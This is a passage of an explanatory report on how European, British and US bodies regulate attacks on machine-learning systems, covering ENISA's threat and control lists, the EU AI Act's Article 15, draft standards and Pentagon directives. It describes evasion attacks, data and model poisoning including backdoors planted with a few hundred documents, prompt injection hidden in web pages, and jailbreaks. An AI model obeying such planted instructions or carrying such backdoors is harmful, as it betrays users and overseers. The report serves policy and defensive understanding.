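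In January 2026, CAISI asked companies and researchers for information on how to secure AI agents. In February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which encourages industry to write standards and supports research on agent security. A standard could specify how an agent proves whose instructions it is following. It would not stop the underlying model from obeying instructions planted in a web page, so developers would still have to restrict what the agent is allowed to do.

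## What did Europe's cybersecurity agencies tell organizations to do?

Europe's cybersecurity agencies told organizations to list what they need to protect in an AI system, work out what could go wrong, and choose security measures to match. Many of the measures are ordinary, such as limiting who can change the training data. The agencies had less to offer against evasion attacks, and researchers had already broken several of the defenses that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, suggested in 2021. Almost all of this advice is voluntary.

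NIST sorts attacks by what the attacker wants, knows and can control. The European agencies mostly start with the organization's data, models and suppliers, and the people responsible for them. The SEI researchers similarly advised NIST to begin with what the owner wants to protect. This approach also suits a security officer who already keeps an inventory of servers and databases and can add a model to it, though an inventory doesn't show whether a defense works.

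### ENISA's list of 74 threats

ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020) follows an AI system through 12 stages, from defining its purpose, through collecting data and training the model, to keeping the system working. It lists the assets (anything of value that needs protection) at each stage and sorts them into six groups: data, models, actors, processes, tools, and "artefacts" such as access lists and design documents. The actors include data engineers, cloud providers and users, whose mistakes can also harm a system.

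The agency then listed possible attackers: criminals, company insiders, states, terrorists, activists, business rivals, and unskilled hackers who use other people's programs. It did not estimate how likely any of them was to attack.

ENISA listed 74 threats in eight categories. One category covers deliberate abuse, while others cover accidents, service outages, natural disasters and legal action. For each threat, ENISA named the affected assets and the kind of harm, so a security officer can, for example, look up every threat to the training data.

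The total overstates how varied the threats are, because ENISA listed adversarial examples, the misclassification they cause, and their ability to transfer between models as three separate threats. ENISA also described adversarial examples as containing changes "imperceptible to the human eye", which excludes visible changes such as the stickers on the stop sign.

ENISA gave little evidence that attacks were happening. It wrote of "reported cases of malicious attacks" and cited three web pages, one each on deepfakes, graffiti that fools road-sign classifiers, and attacks against medical AI. Deepfakes use AI but don't attack it, and the other two pages were about research.

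The list creates no duties, but ENISA pointed out that many organizations already had one under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Anyone who processes personal data must secure it in proportion to the risk. Security is therefore mandatory for a hospital that trains a model on patient records, even though the GDPR does not mention adversarial examples.

ENISA had left particular industries out of the list. Two months later, it covered one of them with the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes where self-driving cars use AI and the security problems it creates. The two bodies recommended regularly checking the security of a car's AI models and data throughout the car's life.

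### Matching threats to controls

The 2020 list did not include countermeasures. ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) added them, based on a review of more than 200 documents, about half of them on security. ENISA reduced the threats to six main ones:

- evasion
- oracle attacks, which work by querying the model
- poisoning
- disclosure of the model or its data
- compromise of a component, such as a software library
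- failure or malfunction, including human error

ENISA then linked each threat to the weaknesses that make it possible, and each weakness to one or more controls, or protective measures. Of the 37 controls, 11 are organizational, such as keeping documentation; 10 are general technical measures, such as securing test systems; and 16 are specific to machine learning. ENISA included the general ones because an attacker who can log in and edit the training data doesn't need a clever algorithm.

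The scheme works fairly well for poisoning. If an organization uses labels from a source it can't vouch for, the control is to find a reliable source. If it can't detect poisoned samples, the control is to clean the data before training. ENISA also suggested enlarging the training set to dilute the poisoned samples, but warned that this helps less against backdoors. Souly and colleagues later supported that warning by finding that 250 documents could plant a backdoor in a language model regardless of how much other text it was trained on.

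### Following evasion through the table

For evasion, the main links in ENISA's table are these:

| Weakness | Control | Techniques listed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks for abnormal inputs | Detect adversarial examples | An added network trained to spot them |
| The design takes little account of evasion | Choose a more resilient design | Defensive distillation, randomization and four others |
| The model never trained on attacks | Add adversarial examples to the training data | Five kinds of adversarial training |
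| The attacker can study a widely known model | Use a model to which attacks transfer less easily | None |
| The attacker controls the inputs | Modify inputs before the model sees them | Random noise, transformation, denoising |
| The outputs reveal too much | Give users less information | Gradient masking |

ENISA also recommended staff training, plans for responding to incidents, and keeping details of the model private.

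If the owner of the stop-sign classifier had done all this, a detector might have noticed the stickers, unless someone had designed them to evade it. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated 10 detection methods, including one of the type ENISA listed. The same year they defeated *defensive distillation*, which trains a second network on the probabilities produced by the first, with the aim of making the second network's answers less sensitive to small changes in the input.

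*Gradient masking* was an even stranger recommendation. The gradient shows an attacker which way to change each pixel. Masking hides it but leaves the model's errors in place, so the attacker can estimate the gradient another way or calculate the attack on a substitute model. In 2018 Carlini, Wagner and Anish Athalye showed that several published defenses looked strong only because they hid the gradient.

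These results were well known. *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024), a survey of defenses from the European standards body ETSI, cites all three papers. ENISA warned in its conclusion that "adaptive attackers" might bypass some controls, but its table does not show which ones researchers had already bypassed. A company could have chosen defensive distillation from the table without learning that the defense had failed four years earlier.

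The remaining controls offer partial protection. ENISA suggested that a model give only its answer, without the probability, but Papernot and colleagues had already attacked MetaMind's classifier using only its answers. ENISA also noted that attackers often need very little information. Modifying the input works against some attacks, but in the GARD tests, JPEG compression did nothing to stop attacks that used a visible patch, similar to a sticker, rather than a faint pattern.

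Adversarial training had the best record, but it protects mainly against the kind of change the developer chose to train against, so the owner would have had to train on signs with stickers. ENISA's table places this control in the data collection and preparation stages, before training begins. The method of Mądry and colleagues instead computes new adversarial examples against the model as it learns, which gives much better protection than a fixed set prepared in advance.

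The controls would have made the attack harder, but they probably would not have stopped a team that knew which ones the owner was using. ENISA acknowledged that there was "no silver bullet" and that nobody had tested the controls in depth or in a standard way. It called for common benchmarks, and for someone to enforce them so that organizations would use the best-performing defenses.

One of the 37 controls is to make sure that the model can handle the conditions in which it will be used. ENISA linked this control to accidental failure rather than evasion, although it sounds like a robustness requirement. ENISA listed no techniques for it.

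### ENISA's later work

ENISA's next reports gave more attention to general security practice. The European Commission's *ENISA publications on AI and cybersecurity* summarizes a framework that ENISA published in 2023 to help organizations apply existing security knowledge to AI. The framework's three layers are ordinary cybersecurity for computers and networks, security specific to AI, and advice for particular industries. ENISA published two case studies at about the same time, one on diagnosing disease from medical images and one on forecasting electricity demand.

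Also in 2023, ENISA examined which existing standards could support the security requirements of the planned AI Act. It concluded that general standards, such as those for managing information security, could reduce many of the risks if organizations had guidance on applying them to AI. That conclusion is plausible for stolen data or a compromised software library. Such standards help much less with evasion, because researchers had no dependable defense for a standard to describe.

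ENISA has recently paid more attention to attackers who use AI. Its 2025 annual threat report treated AI mainly as a tool for criminals, especially for writing phishing messages, but it also covered attacks on AI systems and their suppliers.

### Britain's principles for developers

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was more skeptical about the research than ENISA was. Its *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) warned that many defenses "may be imperfect, or untested outside of the research domain". It described some techniques for finding poisoned data as a last resort for organizations that must use data they don't trust.

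The NCSC began by looking for ways to attack a typical machine learning project at each stage. It turned the results into 16 principles about how an organization should work, from training developers to disposing of old models. A table shows which principles matter most to developers, senior managers and IT security staff. The NCSC stressed that the principles were not a checklist and that each organization should decide how much risk to accept.

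The most useful advice on evasion concerns the system around the model. The NCSC asked designers to work out what would happen if the model's error rate suddenly rose, and how anyone would notice, since the model can't be relied on to report its own errors. Designers can then add fixed rules that limit the damage. For example, a car could compare the sign classifier's output with a map and slow down if the two disagree. Such rules could work even against an attack nobody has seen before, but the NCSC noted that they can make the model less useful.

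Britain's NCSC suggested making robustness a requirement, and using adversarial training to meet it, where anyone can supply the inputs and a wrong answer would be catastrophic. It also recommended automated tests and listed the tools from DARPA's GARD program, which was still running at the time, first among its examples. Using these tools was optional.

Both the NCSC and ENISA encouraged organizations to use models that people can understand, even if those models are simpler. The NCSC added that simpler models may be open to fewer kinds of attack. ENISA saw a trade-off, because a model that is easy to understand can also be easier to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues had shown that even the simplest linear classifier is vulnerable, so using a simple model does not prevent evasion, though staff can spot its odd behavior more easily.

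A machine learning specialist told Tech Monitor that the principles were a positive step but "vague" on details. The criticism is fair, because a developer can learn from them that a model needs testing against attacks, but not how many attacks it should withstand. The May 2024 version, NCSC's *Machine learning principles*, still does not specifically cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. This gap matters more now that developers use the method to train chatbots and agents.

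The NCSC wrote in a separate 2023 blog post on prompt injection that there were "no failsafe security measures that will remove this risk" and advised caution about putting a language model into any high-risk system. NIST later gave similar advice in its taxonomy.

### Guidelines from many governments

In November 2023 the NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA, published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. As the Journal of Cyber Policy reported in *UK's NCSC Publishes "The Guidelines for Secure AI System Development"*, 21 other agencies and ministries joined the NCSC, including those of France, Germany, Israel and Japan. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM contributed too.

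The guidelines cover design, development, deployment and operation. Their main recommendation is that the companies that build AI systems take responsibility for security instead of leaving it to customers, who usually can't inspect or retrain a model. They present adversarial machine learning as a set of risks on top of ordinary cybersecurity risks. Many governments could agree on the text partly because it didn't bind them or set a level of resistance to attack that systems had to reach.

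### Germany's audit criteria

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had already taken a stricter approach in February 2021, when it published criteria for AI services sold through the cloud. A provider describes its security measures, and an independent auditor checks them and writes a report that customers can read. The security and robustness criteria cover assessing threats such as evasion and poisoning, testing the model against them, and dealing with any remaining risk.

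An audit gives a customer evidence beyond the provider's own claims. But the BSI set no minimum score for a model under attack, so the customer still has to judge whether the protection is good enough for the intended use. The criteria are voluntary unless a customer or regulator requires the audit report.

### How a British code became a European standard

The British government published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. It drew on the NCSC's earlier work, which the government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists among its sources. The code's 13 principles set out what developers, operators and others should each do.

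ETSI then turned the code into a technical specification, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), completed in April. At a workshop of Poland's EU presidency, Cadzow presented ETSI's program and traced the specification to Britain's public consultation on the code. Britain had left the EU five years earlier, but ETSI also has members from outside it.

Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reports that ETSI divided the 13 principles into 72 "trackable" principles, covering a system from design to end of life. This makes it easier for an organization to record which principles it has met. The principles include evaluating threats and identifying, tracking and protecting assets, as ENISA recommended in 2020.

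In December 2025 ETSI issued a new version, with the same title, as a full European Standard, EN 304 223. It applies to generative AI as well as older kinds of neural network. It addresses risks including data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*. A buyer can now cite a single standard in a contract instead of choosing among guidelines from several agencies.

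Being a European standard does not make EN 304 223 part of EU law. Estonia's standards body, EVS, adopted it effective December 31, 2025, and lists no related EU directive or regulation in its catalog. Unless the EU's Official Journal cites it as a harmonised standard, a company that follows it still has to show for itself that its system meets the AI Act's requirements.

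## How did resistance to adversarial examples become a legal duty in the EU?

In 2019 an expert group asked AI developers to build systems that could withstand attacks, and in 2024 the EU's AI Act made this a legal requirement for high-risk AI. Article 15 of the Act lists adversarial examples and data poisoning among the threats developers must address. The Act doesn't specify how much resistance is enough, and the technical standard that should help define this was still a draft in mid-2026. The EU has postponed Article 15, so no company has to comply with it until December 2027 at the earliest.

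### One heading for faults and attacks

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI to advise it. CSER, a Cambridge research center that studies extreme risks, reports that the 52 experts came from technology companies, advocacy groups and universities. Shahar Avin, who had warned officials about adversarial examples in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, contributed advice, but CSER does not say what he recommended.

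The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final version on April 8, 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). "Trustworthy AI" is the policy term for AI that has a listed set of desirable properties. The group's voluntary guidelines listed seven, including "technical robustness and safety", which included resilience to attack. A car that misreads a sign would fall short of this property whether the cause was fog or a sticker.

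In January 2020 the Commission's Joint Research Centre connected these principles to the technical research. In *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence*, Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez (2020) distinguished models that perform poorly in normal conditions from models that perform well but have hidden weaknesses. They noted that such a weakness can cause a failure by chance or because an attacker exploits it. Their main example of unreliable AI was a 2018 crash in Arizona that involved no attacker. A self-driving car killed a pedestrian after its software had classified the person as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle in the seconds before impact.

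Hamon and colleagues described three weaknesses specific to AI: data poisoning, adversarial examples and "model flaws". They used "model flaws" to mean weaknesses in the mathematics of the learning method, such as a network design known to handle noise badly. All three terms later appeared in Article 15. The drafters may have taken them from the Hamon report, but the first two were already common in the research literature.

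Researchers had broken one defense, defensive distillation, and others had improved it. Hamon and colleagues expected attackers and defenders to keep responding to each other in this way. They proposed certifying AI systems through a risk assessment and extensive testing, but warned that no test could strictly guarantee resistance to attack. They also asked whether a certificate should expire, since a model that keeps learning can behave very differently after a few updates.

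The Commission's White Paper on AI followed in February 2020, with options for a future law. Under "robustness and accuracy", the Commission considered requiring resilience to open attacks and to subtler manipulation of data or algorithms. Scottish Government officials agreed in *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence*, but called adversarial attacks an unsolved problem, particularly in computer vision. They thought the law urgently needed to clarify what level of robustness would be appropriate. CSER, in its *Response to the European Commission’s consultation on AI*, asked the Commission to interpret robustness as dealing with both errors and attacks.

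### The 2021 split

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies the proposal as the first official document to separate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to put attacks under cybersecurity. A recital in the proposal (an introductory paragraph that explains the reasons for a law) linked cybersecurity to data poisoning and "adversarial attacks", according to a copy on Parltrack, a website that tracks the European Parliament's work.

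The Commission also had to explain why a law was necessary, since companies already want their products to work. It conceded in its impact assessment that a business would have to ensure this without a law, but argued that a legal requirement would force "substandard operators" to improve. Companies have less incentive to prevent attacks than ordinary faults, because a customer soon notices a face recognition system that fails in poor light but may not learn that it's easy to fool until someone fools it.

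| Document | Where it places attacks | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Expert group's guidelines, April 2019 | Technical robustness and safety | Voluntary |
| Joint Research Centre report, January 2020 | Reliability | Technical advice |
| White Paper, February 2020 | Robustness and accuracy | Options for discussion |
| Proposed AI Act, April 2021 | Cybersecurity | Draft law |
| AI Act, 2024 | Cybersecurity, though a recital still uses "technical robustness" | Binding, except for the recitals |

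Parliament and the member states changed the wording of the AI Act before adopting it. *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) quotes part of the proposed Article 15, which required high-risk systems to "be resilient" to errors and faults. The final version requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" and adds that providers must take technical and organizational measures against errors. The Act came into force on August 1, 2024, but most of its requirements were to apply later.

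### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 covers only high-risk AI systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, machinery and toys. The second is AI used in sensitive areas such as education, employment and law enforcement, if it poses a significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A spam filter would normally fall outside both groups, even if it is easy to fool.

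The main duty falls on the *provider*, the company or public body that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. An organization that uses the system, which the Act calls a *deployer*, must take suitable measures to ensure it follows the provider's instructions. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system therefore does not have to test the model against adversarial examples, but it may have to restrict access to the computer that runs it if the instructions require it.

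The official text, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 15*, has five paragraphs:

1. High-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.
2. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and ways to measure accuracy and robustness.
3. Providers must state the system's accuracy, and the measures of accuracy they used, in the instructions.
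4. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies.
5. Systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities.

Paragraph 4 is about robustness to errors, which can come from the system itself or from its surroundings, including the people and other systems it interacts with. Providers can meet the requirement partly through backups or fail-safe plans, such as handing a decision to a person when a sensor stops working. The paragraph also covers feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning after its release uses its own biased outputs as new training data.

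Paragraph 5 is about cybersecurity and contains the list of attacks. Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

- *data poisoning*
- *model poisoning*, or manipulation of pre-trained components that the provider uses in training
- *adversarial examples or model evasion*
- *confidentiality attacks*, which extract information about the training data or the model
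- *model flaws*, which the Act does not define

The list does not include prompt injection, but it is not exhaustive. An instruction hidden in a web page can alter an AI agent's output, so paragraph 5 should cover it if the agent is part of a high-risk system. It is less clear whether paragraph 5 covers direct prompt injection, because the attacker is the system's own user and may not count as an unauthorized third party. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets Article 15 as covering attempts by "users or third parties" to get around safeguards. That reading would give better protection, but it goes beyond the literal wording of paragraph 5.

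### How much resistance is "appropriate"?

The word "appropriate" lets one article apply to both toys and systems that police use, but it leaves providers unsure when to stop testing. Other articles give some guidance. Article 8 requires providers to consider the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. Article 9 requires them to manage risk continuously and allows some risk to remain if it is acceptable.

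Nolte and colleagues conclude that the Act does not require complete resistance to attack, because no provider can guarantee it. A provider must instead weigh cybersecurity against the Act's other requirements and reconsider the balance as research advances. A defense that was adequate when the provider sold the system may therefore become inadequate after someone publishes a better attack.

They also point out that the wording is stricter for accidents than for attacks. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors but only "resilient" to attackers. They suggest this is because a provider has more control over its own system's faults than over what attackers do. The distinction could be awkward in practice. In the Software Engineering Institute's example, a camera system tends to miss people in winter hats. The failure falls under paragraph 4 if a visitor wears the hat because of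 the cold, but under paragraph 5, with its slightly lower standard, if an intruder wears it to avoid the camera, even though the intruder can repeat the failure at will.

Article 15 sets no numerical threshold for robustness or cybersecurity, so providers still have to choose and defend their own. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which includes a compliance checklist for hiring systems, asks providers which "numerical threshold" corresponds to an appropriate level of robustness, and asks the same about cybersecurity.

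### Other unclear terms

The most confusing term is "robustness", which machine learning researchers divide into two kinds. *Adversarial robustness* is resistance to evasion and related attacks, and *non-adversarial robustness* is the ability to cope with noise or changed conditions. Nolte and colleagues map the first to "cybersecurity" in Article 15 and the second to "robustness". Under this mapping, an engineer who shows that a model resists the attacks of Mądry and colleagues would have evidence for paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, rather than paragraph 4, on robustness.

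The Act is not consistent about this. Recital 27, which summarizes the expert group's guidelines, treats resistance to attempts to alter a system's use as part of "technical robustness". Nolte and colleagues think this wording is left over from the guidelines. Recitals are not strictly binding, so Nolte and colleagues' reading fits the Act better than one that puts adversarial examples under paragraph 4.

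Not all later papers use Nolte and colleagues' terminology. *Regulating AI Agents* cites them but uses "robustness" in Article 15 to mean resistance to deliberate attempts to bypass safeguards. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) groups adversarial attacks, component failures and gradual changes in data under "technical robustness and safety", the expert group's old heading. The terms may not matter to a company that tests for all of these, but they matter more if a regulator asks whether the company met the stricter standard or the weaker one.

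The AI Act uses "cybersecurity" to mean protection against deliberate attacks, while the EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines it broadly enough to include accidents. Providers have to work with both definitions because a certificate issued under the 2019 law can count as proof of compliance with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the certificate covers them.

Nolte and colleagues found several more gaps:

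- **System and model.** The Act regulates whole systems, while most research tests models alone. They argue that a provider must assess each component and then the combined system. A robust model gives little protection if an attacker can edit the database it relies on.
- **Consistent performance.** The Act doesn't define "consistently" or "lifecycle". A provider could measure how much a robustness score varies over time, but some variation is unavoidable, and nobody has set a limit.
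- **AI-specific vulnerabilities.** They propose a test: if replacing the AI model with rules written by people would remove a weakness, then the weakness is specific to AI. By this test, the stop-sign stickers exploit an AI-specific weakness and a stolen password does not.
- **Organizational measures.** Paragraph 4 requires them and paragraph 5 does not, although staff training and control over who can change the data are among the more dependable protections against poisoning.
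- **Model flaws.** They consider this term vague and without an established equivalent in machine learning. They suggest reading it as any flaw that lets someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability.

The Joint Research Centre's report supports Nolte and colleagues' interpretation of the last term, though they do not cite it. In the report, Hamon and colleagues used the term for weaknesses in a learning method that an attacker can exploit, not for ordinary programming mistakes. Their definition isn't binding either, but it came from the Commission's scientists a year before the proposal.

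The analysis is a close reading of the text, and Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that they had no evidence of how companies apply it. That evidence will take some time to appear because Article 15 has been postponed.

### What Article 55 asks of the largest models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities could significantly affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission can change this threshold or classify models below it as posing systemic risk.

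Article 55 requires the providers of these models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" and to carry out and document adversarial tests, such as red teaming. A recital lists the dangers: accidental leaks of the model, unauthorized releases, theft, cyberattacks and ways around safety measures, such as jailbreaks. A code of practice for general-purpose models has a separate security commitment on protecting the model itself.

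Article 55 does not mention robustness to errors, so the makers of the largest models have no explicit duty to keep them working well when data are noisy or conditions change, while the maker of a high-risk exam-grading system has one. Nolte and colleagues found nothing in the Act that explains this difference. They suspect it resulted from political negotiations, since general-purpose models were not in the Commission's first draft and drew wide public attention while legislators were still debating the Act. The gap narrows when a company builds such a model into a high-risk system, because that system must satisfy Article 15.

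Lawyers could also argue over whether an "adequate" level is lower than an "appropriate" one, since "adequate" can suggest a bare minimum in English. But Nolte and colleagues note that the French, Spanish, German and Italian versions each use a single word for both, which makes it less likely that the difference is deliberate.

### The standards and the new dates

The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act by April 30, 2025, including specifications for robustness and cybersecurity. The work took longer, and in October 2025 the two bodies agreed on an exceptional shortcut. If national members approve a draft at the public enquiry stage, the bodies can publish it without a formal vote (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They then address comments from the enquiry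 only in the next version, so the first edition could contain problems that reviewers have already found.

CEN-CENELEC published the draft cybersecurity standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), in May 2026. Its scope repeats the list of attacks in Article 15 almost word for word. For each kind of attack, the draft has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling it. It also defines direct and indirect prompt injection and has a clause on threats to generative AI, so it is closer to NIST's taxonomy than the Act is.

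CEN-CENELEC promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is good enough, but if a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider can use another and justify the choice in its documentation. This flexibility is sensible because so many published defenses have failed, but two companies could follow the standard and reach very different levels of protection.

Like ENISA's 2020 report, the draft defines adversarial examples too narrowly, as inputs with a "small perturbation". The draft's definition of model evasion has no such limit and would cover visible stickers on a stop sign.

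DIN, the German standards body, lists July 15, 2026, as the end of the draft's public enquiry (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). The standard will bring no legal benefit until the Official Journal cites the final version.

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) found that the definition of robustness and the related provisions were still underspecified, and that it was unclear how much detail the standards would provide. Paragraph 4, the stricter of the two duties, therefore has no clear measure.

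Article 15 was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, legislators separated the AI amendments from the rest and hurried them through so that they would take effect before August 2. Cooley, another law firm, reports that the amendments came into force on July 27, 2026.

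The new dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, are:

- **December 2, 2027**, for stand-alone systems in areas such as biometrics, employment, education and migration
- **August 2, 2028**, for AI in products with their own EU safety rules

The postponement does not cover Article 55, which has applied since August 2025. The makers of the largest models therefore had to start protecting them from attack more than two years before the first high-risk systems must meet Article 15.

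### What the maker of a face-matching system would have to show

Suppose a company sells police software that searches recorded video from train stations for people on a wanted list. This is a high-risk use because it identifies people at a distance. Software that only confirms that travelers match their own passports would not be in the same category.

The company would first have to describe how police will use the software, including the cameras, the lighting and the people who check the results. These details determine what "appropriate" means. If a trained officer checks every match, the system can tolerate more false matches than one that locks a gate automatically.

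To meet paragraph 4, the company would need evidence that the software copes with dim light, blurred faces, old photographs and broken cameras. Hamon and colleagues describe how to test this by altering ordinary pictures to imitate snow, fog and sensor noise. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* adds stress tests, checks for changes in the data, and deliberately caused faults in a realistic setting. If the software learns from matches that officers confirm, the company must also deal with feedback loops, in which one wrong confirmation could add an innocent person's face to a suspect's file and make the same mistake more likely.

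For paragraph 5, the company would have to consider each kind of attack. The table gives possible examples of each and the sort of evidence the company might offer.

| Attack | Example | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone plants training photos so that the software ignores anyone wearing a certain badge | Records of where the photos came from, tests for backdoors |
| Model poisoning | A face recognition model from a supplier already contains a backdoor | Checks on the supplier, inspection of the model |
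| Adversarial examples | A wanted person wears glasses with a printed pattern | Tests with real glasses, made by testers who know the model |
| Confidentiality attack | Someone reconstructs a face from the training data through repeated queries | Limits on queries, measurements of leakage |
| Model flaws | Someone exploits a network design that copes badly with noise | Comparison with other designs |

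Suppose the software finds 95 percent of wanted people in test videos, but only 40 percent of those wearing the patterned glasses. After adversarial training, it finds 75 percent of people in the glasses and 92 percent of everyone else on the list. The defense restores 35 of the 55 lost percentage points, which gives it a score of 0.64 on DARPA's Defense Figure of Merit. That score would have met GARD's first-phase goal for images but missed its second-phase goal. Under Article 15, the company has to argue that 75 percent is appropriate, for example by showing that no published method does much better without causing other harm.

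The software could catch more people in glasses by accepting weaker matches, but it would then flag more innocent people. If the cameras record 100,000 faces a day, raising the false match rate from 0.01 to 0.05 percent would increase daily false matches from 10 to 50. Each could lead to a wrongful arrest. The Act protects fundamental rights as well as security, so the version that best resists attacks may not comply.

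A company that reported only overall accuracy could make a serious weakness look trivial. Suppose a test contains 10,000 faces, of which 100 belong to wanted people in patterned glasses. Without the defense, the glasses raise the number of misses in that group from 5 to 60, yet overall accuracy falls by only 0.55 percentage points. Nolte and colleagues warn about such selective reporting, which they call "robustness hacking". The company should therefore report results under attack separately, and it must also report accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom police will use the system.

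Finally, the company has to put the evidence in its technical documentation and pass a conformity assessment before it can attach the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. For biometric systems, a company that fully applies harmonised standards can choose to assess itself. If the standards don't exist or the company doesn't follow them, an outside body has to review its documentation and quality procedures and decide whether finding 75 percent of disguised suspects is enough.

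## What have defense ministries required of their own AI systems?

The EU AI Act does not cover AI used only for military purposes, so defense ministries set their own rules. The United States and Britain have ordered their forces to build AI that can withstand attack and to test it before use. Neither country's main rules set a minimum score for systems under attack, so project leaders largely decide what counts as a pass.

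### The Pentagon's "reliable" principle

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, military AI has to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. None of the five mentions attacks on AI. The closest is "reliable", which requires each system to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and the department to test its "safety, security and effectiveness" within those uses for as long as the system exists.

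The Pentagon's principles came from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers. In October 2019 the board's *AI Principles* proposed testing for "safety, security, and robustness". The Pentagon replaced "robustness" with "effectiveness" and did not explain the change in its announcement. Attacks still fall under "security", but a tester can measure effectiveness without staging an attack. The board had named adversarial attacks among the obstacles to reliable AI and recommended "adaptive red teaming".

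Suppose the Army buys software that finds tanks in drone video. Read strictly, the principle would require the Army to check who could have tampered with the training data, attack the finished model with patterns painted on real vehicles, and repeat both after every update. But the principle requires testing only within the defined use. If that use is "finding tanks in the desert by day", it includes tanks painted with misleading patterns, but a test set of ordinary tank pictures doesn't. The software could find 95 percent of the tanks in the test and still miss every tank painted this way.

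The board warned that fully testing several AI systems that work together "may in fact be impossible", because they can get into too many states. It wanted the Pentagon to define benchmarks for reliability, build new test facilities where necessary, and fund university research on AI safety, security and robustness. It also thought the amount of testing should depend on the stakes.

The "reliable" principle names no official, deadline or test. CSET's *A Common Language for Responsible AI* calls the five principles "not quite sufficient" for putting responsible AI into practice. In June 2022 the Pentagon published the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a plan that assigned specific work on the principles.

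### What the Pentagon's specialists couldn't yet test

The military had people who understood adversarial machine learning when it adopted the principles. Some belonged to a working group on adversarial AI from across the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse et al., 2020) described the group's plans. The paper's seven authors worked for Army research centers, the National Security Agency, West Point's Army Cyber Institute and the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. One of them, Nathaniel Bastian, later ran DARPA's SABER program.

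The group chose three topics: where trustworthy AI overlaps with resistance to attack, how to defend a whole system, and how different kinds of model fail. It was a forum for sharing work and finding partners, so it could not require weapons programs to do any testing.

Shipp and colleagues complained that most research protected only the finished model and neglected earlier stages, such as data collection. They also reported that defenses developed for images and spam had limited success in protecting computer networks. A program that detects network intruders, for example, often learns what normal traffic looks like and flags anything unusual. If it keeps learning from live traffic, it is vulnerable to a "boiling frog" attack, in which the attacker makes the traffic a little stranger each day, never enough to set off an alarm, until the program accepts the real intrusion as normal.

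They also explained why a few successful attacks are weak evidence of risk. Some classes of object are easier to attack than others, so testers need random samples, and they need to put the same limit on every attack, such as a fixed share of data it can poison. Even then, an average can mislead, because a monitor that stops 99 percent of intrusions has still failed if the one it misses shuts down a command center.

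Shipp and colleagues, Pentagon specialists writing in a personal capacity, said that methods for evaluating the security of AI models "have not been sufficiently investigated to date". In the same year, the Pentagon promised to test the security of its AI. Shipp and colleagues also thought there had been too little research on matching each risk to a defense, which ENISA attempted a year later.

### The 2023 directive on autonomous weapons

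In January 2023, the Department of Defense explicitly required weapons that use AI to resist attack. Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the armed services and defense agencies to use "robust AI" in these weapons, to make each one "resilient in real-world settings and against adversarial attacks and spoofing" (feeding a system false signals).

The new directive replaced the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), which already called for "rigorous" checks of hardware and software and realistic tests. The 2012 version appeared about a year before researchers found an effective way to fool neural networks. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons and concluded that it "revises, but does not radically change" the old policy. That description is fair for the policy on human control, but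 the clause on robust AI is new, since it takes its definition of the term from the 2022 plan.

The directive sets no calendar deadlines. Instead, it ties the checks to stages in a weapon's life:

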